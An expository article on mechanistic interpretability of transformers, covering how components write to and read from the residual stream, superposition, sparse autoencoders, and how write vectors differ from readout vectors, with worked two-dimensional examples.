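# Directions and subspaces as mechanisms: how the parts of a transformer write to and read from the residual stream

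## The residual stream, and what it means to write to it and read from it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It computes these logits through arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what each part of that arithmetic does.

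Much of the research since 2021 has studied directions in the space of a network's activations, or subspaces that combine several directions, rather than the more obvious unit, the single neuron. Either a direction or a subspace may involve every coordinate a little. The case for studying them starts with how a transformer's components are connected. The components have no direct connections to one another. Each takes its input from a shared running total and adds a vector to it.

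Researchers in this field usually study GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose 3,072 neurons process each position separately. The model holds a vector of 768 numbers at every token position.

### The stream as a sum

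That vector begins as the token's embedding, a learned list of 768 numbers, plus a second learned vector for the token's place in the text. Each head and each neuron then adds a vector of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes out what it holds at position i when a given layer receives it:

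x(i) = embedding(i) + position(i) + Σ Δ_c(i), summed over every component c in earlier layers

Here Δ_c(i) is the vector that component c added at that position. The equation is exact. Many newer models lack the position term because they encode position in the attention computation instead. A write stays in the sum unless a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do this. The output weights of these neurons point almost opposite to their input weights, as one would expect from neurons that remove information to free space in the stream.

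The equation splits the input of any component into vectors, each with a known origin. These vectors are not independent contributions, because each later one depends on the earlier ones, usually nonlinearly. Deleting an early write therefore changes many later writes too.

The stream itself does no processing. It also has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so components have to share dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there are 100 neurons upstream for every dimension, and about as many downstream. The architecture also gives no reason to expect an individual coordinate, such as coordinate 417, to mean anything. If one rotated the whole 768-dimensional space, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave as before (normalisation,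 treated below, is a small complication).

### Directions, projections and an example in two dimensions

A direction can carry meaning. It is a line through the origin, specified by a vector of length 1. Writing a feature along a direction means adding some multiple of that unit vector to the stream. Reading the feature means taking the dot product of the stream with the unit vector, which is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products.

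Suppose the stream had only two dimensions. One component writes feature A along (0.8, 0.6), and another writes feature B along (−0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and they are perpendicular (orthogonal), since their dot product is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. On some input, A has strength 2 and B has strength 1. The first component adds (1.6, 1.2) and the second adds (−0.6, 0.8), so the stream holds (1, 2).

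Each coordinate mixes the two features. The values 1 and 2 match the two strengths in swapped order only by coincidence. If A's strength rises to 3, the stream holds (1.8, 2.6). Both strengths can still be recovered with dot products. The dot product of (1, 2) with (0.8, 0.6) is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, the strength of A, and its dot product with (−0.6, 0.8) is −0.6 + 1.6 = 1, the strength of B. Any later component whose input weights point along one of those directions recovers that feature and is unaffected by the other.

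A subspace is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding some set of directions. Projecting a vector onto a subspace keeps the part that lies inside it and drops the rest. If the directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the projection is the sum of each direction multiplied by its dot product with the vector. Projecting (1, 2) onto A's direction gives 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2), which is what A's component wrote.

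In two dimensions, at most two directions can be perpendicular to each other. If a third component wrote a feature along (0, 1) with strength 1, the reading of A would rise by 0.6 and the reading of B by 0.8, and both would be wrong. This interference is usually much smaller in high-dimensional spaces. The cosine of the angle between two unit vectors is their dot product, and Wang proves that for two random directions in d dimensions, the square of the cosine averages 1/d. In GPT-2 small, the typical cosine is therefore about √(1/768), or 0.036, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. A feature of strength 1 along a random direction would typically change the reading of another feature by about 0.036. These errors add up, and a hundred such features active together would typically shift a reading by about 0.36. But if few features are active at a time, the stream can carry more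 features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

### What an attention head reads and writes

An attention head does two separable things. It determines how much to read from each earlier position, and it transforms what it reads into a vector that is added to the residual stream at the current position.

An attention head has four learned matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V each reduce a 768-number stream vector to 64 numbers, producing its query, key and value respectively, and W_O expands 64 numbers back to 768. The head takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at each position so far, and softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by W_O and adds it to the stream.

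Queries, keys and values are only intermediate steps, though, and Elhage and colleagues multiply them away:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V

The score between the current position i and a source position j is then x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j), up to a fixed scaling. The head writes the sum over j of A(i, j) W_OV x(j) to the residual stream at i, where A(i, j) is the attention weight. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from there and in what form.

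Both products are 768 by 768 matrices, but each reduces its input to 64 numbers before producing an output. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple operations. Each operation takes the dot product of the input with a unit vector, multiplies it by a non-negative number (the singular value), and outputs the result along another unit vector. The input vectors are perpendicular to one another, as are the output vectors. The number of nonzero singular values is the matrix's rank, which is at most 64 for these two matrices. The head therefore copies from a read subspace of at most 64 dimensions and adds to a write subspace of at most 64. Any part of the input perpendicular to the read subspace has no effect on what the head copies. Within that subspace, the head most amplifies the directions with the largest singular values. Each head writes to at most a twelfth of the stream's dimensions,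 so two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap.

Heads in one layer work in parallel. Standard code stacks their results and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals running each head alone and adding the outputs, though it can look as if the matrix mixes the heads. They also point out that much of attention is linear, apart from the softmax. If we run the model once, record all the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen, every head becomes a fixed linear map. In a model without MLPs, the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens (again leaving normalisation aside).

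### Neurons, and the virtual weights between components

An MLP neuron is simpler. It takes the dot product of the residual stream x with a read direction r, applies a nonlinear function g, and adds g(r · x) times a write direction w to the stream. The two directions need not be similar. In GPT-2, g is a smooth curve that pushes negative inputs towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Because g is nonlinear, we can't replace an MLP with the product of its weight matrices, as we can for a head with frozen attention.

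Between a writer and a reader, however, the only operation is addition. When one neuron adds a × w₁ to the stream, the input of a later neuron with read direction r₂ shifts by a × (r₂ · w₁), however many layers lie between them. For whole layers, the number r₂ · w₁ becomes a matrix, the later layer's input weights times the earlier layer's output weights. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. In the two-dimensional example, a component that reads along (0.8, 0.6) has a virtual weight of 1 with the component that writes A and 0 with the one that writes B.

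A head can read an earlier head's output through its queries, keys or values, so each pair of heads has three matrix products, one each for Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. The embedding and the unembedding (the final matrix, which turns the stream into logits) can be multiplied in the same way. Their product describes what the model would predict from the current token alone, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

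A virtual weight describes how a writer could affect a reader, given the model's parameters. It does not show whether the writer is ever active on inputs where the reader matters. The composition score has the same limit, since it condenses such a product of weights into one number.

### Layer normalisation, the part that is only nearly linear

One step between the stream and its readers complicates all of this. Before each attention layer, each MLP and the unembedding, a transformer normalises the stream vector. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm:

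LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the mean of the 768 numbers, σ is their standard deviation, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Most of this is harmless. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation that removes one fixed direction, the one in which all coordinates are equal. One can absorb γ and β into the next layer's weights. RMSNorm, the other common variant, skips the subtraction of the mean.

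The remaining step, division by σ, does depend on the input. But σ is a single number per position, so dividing by it scales every direction equally and preserves the ratios between readings. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that σ also varies little between inputs, except at the first position and at end-of-text markers. He replaced it with a constant in one place after another while training GPT-2 small on about 500 million further tokens. The altered model reached a loss of 3.000 on held-out web text, against 2.966 for a copy with normal LayerNorm and the same extra training. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, then did the same for every size of GPT-2 up to 1.5 billion parameters. The largest model's loss rose by only about 0.03 on a filtered test set.

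These results make it unlikely that much of GPT-2's computation depends on LayerNorm's nonlinearity, but σ still can't be ignored in the original models. When Heimersheim froze every σ at once, the model broke irreparably. Baroni and colleagues tested the common shortcut of estimating a head's direct effect on the logits with σ held fixed. In unmodified GPT-2 small, the estimates were off by an average of 49 percent of the true effect. They also found that the first token's vector is roughly ten times as long as the others, and that a few neurons in GPT-2 medium's last MLP layer, which adjust the prediction's confidence, stop affecting the loss once σ is constant. Treating normalisation as linear seems safe for finding which directions a component responds to, but risky for measuring how strongly it responds.

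### Ablation and patching

A model's weights show which components could influence each other, but researchers have to intervene on a running model to find out which ones do. In an ablation, they remove a component's contribution, or fix it at its average, and see how the model's performance suffers. The choice of replacement value can affect the results. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results when they set outputs to zero, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant, and they switched to averages.

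In patching, researchers run the model on one input but replace an activation with its value from a run on another input. They then measure how much this changes the output, usually the difference between two logits. Path patching is a narrower version that changes only what one component receives from another, leaving the sending component's other direct paths unchanged.

Both tools work on a subspace as well as on a whole component, and the two-dimensional example shows why the choice of subspace matters. Subtracting the projection onto A's direction from (1, 2) leaves (−0.6, 0.8), where A has strength 0 and B still has strength 1. Setting the first coordinate to zero instead leaves (0, 2), where A has strength 1.2 and B has strength 1.6, so both strengths are wrong and neither feature has been removed. For a patch, suppose A has strength 5 on a second input. Replacing only the part of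 (1, 2) along A's direction with the corresponding part from the second input gives (3.4, 3.8), from which a later component reads A as 5 and B, unchanged, as 1.

### Two circuits

A circuit is a set of components that together produce some behaviour. The best-understood circuit continues repeated text. If token A was followed by B earlier, and A appears again, the model predicts B. This circuit uses two heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, attends from each token to the one before it and writes information about that earlier token into the stream, so the stream at B's position contains information about A. When A appears again, the second head, the induction head, forms a query from it that matches keys containing information about A. The induction head therefore attends to B, and its OV matrix copies B towards the output. Its keys depend on what the first head wrote,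 which is called K-composition. This dependence on an earlier layer explains why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

The rule does not depend on what A and B are, so it works even on random tokens. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) therefore define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated random sequence, where it attends to the token that followed last time and raises that token's logit. They also claim that such heads account for most of a model's ability to predict better as its context grows. The evidence for this is causal in small models and correlational in large ones. Induction heads do occur in larger models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that in Llama-3-8B about 3 percent of heads, or about 30 of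 1,024, put an average attention of 0.3 or more on the predicted token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe a second kind of induction head that copies whole words. When they ablated the token-by-token kind, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

The other circuit performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is repeated. Two induction heads contribute to this signal. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass the signal to the queries of the name-mover heads. This makes the name-mover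 heads attend less to "John", leaving most of their attention on "Mary", and they copy whatever they attend to. The signal carries both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the greater effect.

Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy, probably because it scores the predicted token rather than just the ranking of two names.) Fixing every head outside the circuit at its average preserved 87 percent of the gap between the two logits. But the account is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name-mover heads together, the gap shrank by only 5 percent, because backup heads that normally do something else began to copy the name. A targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal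 affected the circuit and the full model very differently. And the study left the MLPs almost unexamined, although the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated.

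## Why explanations moved from single neurons to directions and populations

Since the indirect-object circuit, most researchers have looked for directions rather than recording what each MLP neuron responds to. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers in 2022 that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" for the idea that networks represent features as directions, and 447 in 2025. It also found that much of this work assumes the hypothesis to justify a method, without testing it. There are several separate arguments for preferring directions, which apply to different parts of a transformer and are not equally strong.

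### Distributed representations and mixed selectivity

The idea is much older than transformers. In 1986, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described distributed representations, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each item and each unit takes part in many patterns. Smolensky argued the same year that the concepts a network computes with need not correspond to its individual units.

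Neuroscientists made a similar shift. Hu, Jiang and colleagues trace it in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), from early work on cells that respond to faces to population coding, in which many cells jointly carry the information. As one example, they cite a 2013 study of the prefrontal cortex in which Rigotti and colleagues could still decode the task variables from the population's activity after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them.

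Many neurons in that region show mixed selectivity, meaning that they respond to combinations of task variables. Suppose A and B are each +1 or −1, and a downstream cell should fire when they are equal. The cell can only take a weighted sum of its inputs and compare it with a threshold. If every neuron responds to A alone or to B alone, no choice of weights works. If one neuron responds to the product A × B, the downstream cell can read that neuron. A neuron that is hard to interpret alone may therefore add a dimension to the population's activity and let a simple downstream cell compute more. So a mixed neuron doesn't prove that a network has too few units, which is the usual explanation among interpretability researchers.

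### Rotating the residual stream

The earlier point that one can rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour is easy to prove. Take any rotation R, a matrix for which RᵀR is the identity. Replace every matrix W_out that writes to the stream with R W_out, and every matrix W_in that reads from it with W_in Rᵀ. If a writer's activations are a, a later reader now receives

W_in Rᵀ R W_out a = W_in W_out a

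which is what it received before. All the coordinates of the stream have changed, but every virtual weight is the same and so are the logits.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, checked this on a model with 200 million parameters. They first replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, which did not hurt performance. They then rotated all the weights at random. The loss rose slightly from about 3.02, by far less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

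Yet trained models do have unusual coordinates. Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers a few coordinates of the stream reach values up to 20 times as large as those of any other. In a typical layer of the 200-million-parameter model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch. Because that cut-off is arbitrary, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. If each feature lay along a random direction, the coordinates of a stream vector should follow a bell curve. Their kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the same vectors were measured in randomly rotated coordinates.

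A basis whose axes stand out like this is called privileged. LayerNorm was not the cause, since the outliers remained after it was replaced. Limited numerical precision was an unlikely cause, because models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers learned just as well. That left Adam, the usual training algorithm, as the main suspected cause. Adam scales each weight's update using running averages of that weight's own gradients, so the axes in which the weights are stored get different treatment from other directions. The three researchers did not claim to have proven this.

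Later experiments make it fairly convincing that Adam causes the outliers. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models with several algorithms. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, which also rescales each weight's update, and about 3 with plain gradient descent. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes the same contrast in a 12-million-parameter model. Plain gradient descent also produced the worst model, so poor training might have explained the missing outliers. But Kaul and colleagues then built a variant of Adam that keeps its running averages in rotated coordinates, which removed the outliers without hurting performance.

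Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates correspond to nothing meaningful in the input, because the same ones stand out whatever the text. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) partly contradicts this, finding that in a set of modern models these coordinates generally work as a specialised module for predicting common tokens. Both could be right, the first about the coordinates' origin and the second about their function, since a model can use something that arose by accident in training. In either case, an outlier coordinate is still a direction that happens to lie along an axis. After a rotation, the model would use the same direction for the same purpose, but the direction would no longer line up with a single coordinate. The rotation argument therefore still holds for what components can read from the stream, though it is wrong as a prediction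 of what trained activations look like.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The rotation argument fails inside an MLP because each neuron passes its own input through a nonlinear function, which does not commute with rotation. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if (1, −1) is first rotated by 90 degrees, it becomes (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the result depends on the axes, the MLP's hidden layer has a privileged basis by design, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons.

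Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some neurons in image classifiers correspond cleanly to one feature, such as a curve at a certain angle, but that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

Polysemantic neurons are suggestive but weak evidence against using single neurons as the unit of explanation. People judge whether the inputs that activate a neuron are unrelated, and the neuron might be responding to a single property that nobody has a word for. We also can't infer much about a neuron's importance from how interpretable it looks. Hu and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task, and other work in which changing single interpretable units did alter the model's behaviour.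 Polysemantic neurons do show that a list with one label per neuron would leave out much of what an MLP represents.

### Superposition in a toy model

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues wanted to see whether a network would store more features than it has dimensions when nothing forced it to, so they built one small enough to understand. The input x is a list of n invented features. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and tries to rebuild it:

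h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The column W_i of W is the direction that stores feature i, and b is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance I_i.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stores depends on how sparse they are. If every feature is always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each, at right angles, and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU stores only as many features as it has dimensions, however sparse the features are.

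The reason is a trade-off. For the version without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σ I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ I_j (W_i · W_j)²

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. For a linear network an extra feature is never worth the interference it causes. The ReLU changes the balance, because it sets negative interference to zero, and a negative b can turn small positive interference into the harmless kind.

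The smallest case can be worked out by hand. It has two equally important features, each active with probability p, and one dimension to store them in. If the network stores the first feature perfectly and always outputs the average for the second, the expected error is p/3 − p²/4. It can instead store the features in opposite directions, as +1 and −1 on the same line. When only one is active, the ReLU recovers it exactly and returns zero for the other. Errors occur only when both are active, and the expected error is p²/3. Sharing the dimension therefore gives four times the error at p = 1, the same error at p = 4/7, and about a ninth of the error at p = 0.1. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained networks of this size over a range of sparsities and importances and also found that the preferred solution switched abruptly, which they compare to a phase change in physics.

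The effect also does not depend on some features being more important than others. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which gives all features equal importance, describes an intermediate regime in which the stored directions already overlap but the network still leaves some features out.

The toy model proves that superposition can arise from ordinary training. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues designed its features to be sparse and independent, and they call it very unclear what carries over to real networks. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for superposition in four families of open language models with up to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its row of the unembedding as its direction. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly in inverse proportion to the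 model's width, as their version of the toy model predicts.

This is weaker support than it seems. GPT-2 small has to fit 50,257 token directions into 768 dimensions, which forces their average squared overlap to be at least about 1/780, and random directions would give 1/768. The result does suggest that these models spread their tokens out about as evenly as they can, instead of bunching them together or ignoring the rare ones. But the architecture requires a model to represent tokens, so the result doesn't show whether hidden layers pack abstract features in the same way. Superposition in those layers remains a well-motivated hypothesis.

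### What a reader receives

Another argument for studying directions and populations holds even if every neuron has a single clear meaning. A later component with read direction r receives from an MLP layer only the sum over neurons k of a_k (r · w_k), where a_k is the neuron's activation and w_k is its write direction. One neuron that contributes 10 therefore has the same effect on that component as ten neurons that contribute 1 each, whatever the neurons mean individually.

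The point is stronger for attention heads, which read and write whole subspaces. No nonlinearity acts separately on each of the 64 numbers that pass from W_V to W_O, so they have no preferred axes either. (The next section covers the resulting symmetries.) A head also often has to pass on more information than a single number can hold. For example, a previous-token head must encode for later heads which of tens of thousands of tokens came before, and a single direction with varying strength would do that badly.

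The architecture gives attention heads no neurons to which an explanation could be reduced. It does set an upper limit on how many dimensions a head can write to, but a head that can write to 64 may use only two or three of them to pass information to a particular later component. Measurement is needed to find out which ones.

### Listing the directions with sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, and there are more of them than dimensions, somebody has to find them. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations. It turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers f and rebuilds x from that list:

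f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc) and x ≈ W_dec f + b_dec

The b terms are learned offsets. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each column of W_dec is a candidate feature direction, and the matching entry of f is its strength. Lee and colleagues mention an early success on Pythia-70M, a small language model, where one feature responded to words beginning with "w".

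Sparse autoencoders produce useful lists of features, but those lists are not a definitive account of what the model represents. The autoencoders reconstruct the model's activations imperfectly, and nobody can interpret what they leave out. A broad feature may split into several narrow ones, or a narrow feature may absorb cases that belong to a broad one. Hu and colleagues also point to evidence that sparse autoencoders do not yield a unique set of features. Autoencoders trained separately on the same model can disagree about individual features, though the subspaces those features occupy are reproducible. If that holds up, the subspaces may be more trustworthy than the individual features.

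### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues make the best recent case for neurons. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They scored each neuron by its estimated contribution to the gap between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms, then left the top scorers unchanged and fixed each of the others at its average value. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the gap. Circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller.

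Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders over neurons, and Arora and colleagues give two reasons. The older method of scoring neurons was noisier. More importantly, earlier work had treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as its "neurons", after the write matrix has mixed the activations into the stream. Circuits in those coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits made of the activations themselves. The rotation argument would lead us to expect this, because information concentrated in a few of the MLP's activations is spread across many of the stream's arbitrary axes.

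They also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From 257 high-scoring neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. In most of the 50 questions of this type that they tested, changing a single neuron's activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

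This makes it hard to argue that neurons are useless as units. But a neuron in a small circuit can be decisive for verb agreement and still respond to five unrelated things in other texts, which the experiment would not reveal. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs principled ways to group them. Their explanation of the Texas question already relies on groups of neurons, which is a step back towards populations.

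Another approach is to train models whose neurons are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. One circuit determines whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. An early MLP has one neuron that detects an opening quote and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening quote and copies the second's output to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

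In weight-sparse transformers, even single coordinates of the residual stream carry meaning. For example, one coordinate in a circuit records how deeply a list is nested. This is consistent with the rotation argument, because rotating a matrix of mostly zeros fills it with nonzero numbers, so requiring weights to be sparse singles out the axes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many individual weights in such models also have a meaning of their own, but that this isn't true of ordinary dense models.

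Sparse models provide only limited evidence about how dense models work. They need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues still find some concepts spread over several nodes, especially in harder tasks. Training can make neurons and coordinates good units of explanation. In an ordinary transformer, however, the MLP's hidden layer is the only place where the architecture favors single units. Explanations can reasonably begin with neurons there, but they have to begin with directions in the residual stream and inside the attention heads.

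### A spread-out feature is not yet a mechanism

None of these arguments shows that a particular subspace is part of the mechanism that produces a model's output. Showing that requires evidence that later components use the information in the subspace, whereas finding that a feature is spread over many units only describes how the model stores information.

In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, a component that reads along feature A's direction is unaffected by feature B. If it were the only later component, B would have no effect on the output, even though B is spread over both coordinates and can be decoded perfectly. Real models may contain many features that can be decoded but don't affect the output. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not need, and in which how accurately a property could be decoded did not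 correspond to how much it mattered for the model's behaviour.

Intervening on a direction gives better evidence of what it does than observing when it is active, which shows only correlation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses the best-known example, a direction that a sparse autoencoder found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The direction was active when the Golden Gate Bridge came up, in several languages and in images, and its strongest activations occurred only then. Researchers then fixed its strength at ten times its normal maximum. When they asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

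Beckmann and Queloz take this as proof that the model actively exploits the feature. It does show that later components respond to the direction. But a value ten times the maximum never occurs in normal use, and a push that large could affect components that ignore the direction on ordinary text. A stronger test would change the activation along the direction within its usual range and check that the output changes as the proposed mechanism predicts.

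## What kind of mathematical object a feature direction is

Researchers usually find a feature's direction in one of two ways. They can train a linear probe, a list of weights whose dot product with an activation predicts whether the feature is present. Or they can subtract the average activation on texts that lack the feature from the average on texts that have it, which gives a steering vector to add to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, both methods produce a vector of 768 numbers. The probe describes how to read the feature and the steering vector describes how to write it, and these directions can differ, although researchers often treat the two vectors as interchangeable.

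### Several hypotheses under one name

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that identify a feature with different mathematical objects. In the oldest version, a feature is a displacement, a vector v by which the activation roughly moves when one property of the input changes, whatever else the input contains. For example, in early word embeddings, "queen" minus "king" was close to "woman" minus "man". In another version, a feature is a readout, a fixed vector w that recovers the property as w · h from any activation h.

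The readout version depends heavily on how one defines the property. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work on a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell whether a square held a black or a white disc with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but they reached 99 percent when distinguishing the current player's discs from the opponent's.

The toy model of superposition relies on a third version, in which an activation is a sparse sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength. This version is ambiguous because different sets of directions, with the strengths adjusted to match, can produce the same activations. Requiring few features to be active at once removes much of the ambiguity. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that if inputs contain at most K features at once, in rich enough combinations, then any other efficient set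 of directions must sometimes use at least 2K of them to describe an input. A set is efficient if no other set improves on its size or sparsity without being worse on the other. The condition on combinations is demanding, and ordinary text may not meet it.

Finally, a feature may need a subspace of several dimensions, as the days of the week seem to.

### Reading and writing with different vectors

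In the earlier two-dimensional example, the two features had perpendicular write directions, so a component could read each feature along its write direction. Suppose instead that one component writes a first feature along (1, 0) and another writes a second along (0.6, 0.8). With strengths z₁ and z₂, the stream holds (z₁ + 0.6 z₂, 0.8 z₂). Reading along (1, 0) gives z₁ + 0.6 z₂, which differs from z₁ whenever the second feature is active.

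A correct readout for the first feature must have a dot product of 1 with (1, 0) and of 0 with (0.6, 0.8). The only vector that does both is (1, −0.75), since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. Its length is 1.25, so its cosine with the write direction (1, 0) is 1/1.25 = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. Similarly, the readout for the second feature is (0, 1.25).

Suppose someone trains a perfect probe for the first feature and adds its weights, (1, −0.75), to the stream. The reading of the first feature rises by 1 + 0.75² = 1.56, but the reading of the second falls by 0.94. The best vector for detecting a feature is therefore a poor one for changing that feature alone. When there are more dimensions than features, a readout is even less likely to match its feature's write direction, because adding any vector perpendicular to all the write directions to the readout doesn't change what it recovers.

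Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, show how extreme the mismatch between a feature's write vector and its readout can be. They take many nearly perpendicular unit vectors, a, b, c₁, c₂ and so on, and give feature i the write vector cᵢ + λa and the readout cᵢ + λb. A feature's readout has a dot product of about 1 with its own write vector and about 0 with any other feature's, so linear reading works. But if λ = 10, the cosine between a feature's own two vectors is only about 0.01, while the cosine between the write vectors of any two features is about 0.99.

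So features can have nearly parallel write directions and still be easy to tell apart. Linear reading requires each readout to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' write vectors. The construction needs long vectors, though. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readings are accurate, each feature's write vector and readout nearly coincide, and different features are nearly perpendicular. They also apply the distinction to sparse autoencoders, where people have disagreed about whether the encoder's or the decoder's weights are the "true" feature. The decoder's column is a write vector and the encoder's row is a readout, so the two can differ without either being wrong.

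### Changing the coordinates

The difference between the two kinds of vector also shows when the coordinates change. Suppose we multiply every activation h by an invertible matrix A. A written vector v is part of the activation, so it becomes Av. A readout w has to change differently if it is to give the same reading as before. It becomes A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A applied to w, because

(A⁻ᵀw) · (Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w · h

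Changing coordinates with the matrix A, whose rows are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), turns the write vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) into (1, 0) and (0, 1). It also turns the two readouts into (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every reading stays the same, but the cosine between the write vectors goes from 0.6 to 0, and the cosine between each feature's readout and its write vector goes from 0.8 to 1. So whether these features are perpendicular depends on which coordinates we use.

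This matters because some changes of a trained model's coordinates correspond to changes in the weights that leave every output the same. Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about the model has to hold under all such changes. If a statement is true for one setting of the weights and false for another that computes the same function, it describes the choice of weights rather than the function. To apply this test, we need to know which changes the architecture allows where we record the activation.

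### Queries, keys and values

Inside an attention head, almost any linear change of coordinates can be made without changing the output. The attention score is the dot product of a query W_Q x(i) with a key W_K x(j). Replacing W_Q by ΛW_Q and W_K by Λ⁻ᵀW_K, where Λ is any invertible 64 by 64 matrix, leaves every score unchanged. Similarly, replacing W_V by ΛW_V and W_O by W_OΛ⁻¹ leaves the OV matrix unchanged. A suitable Λ can make two keys with a cosine of 0.6 perpendicular, just as A did above, so cosines between keys, between queries or between values mean nothing by themselves.

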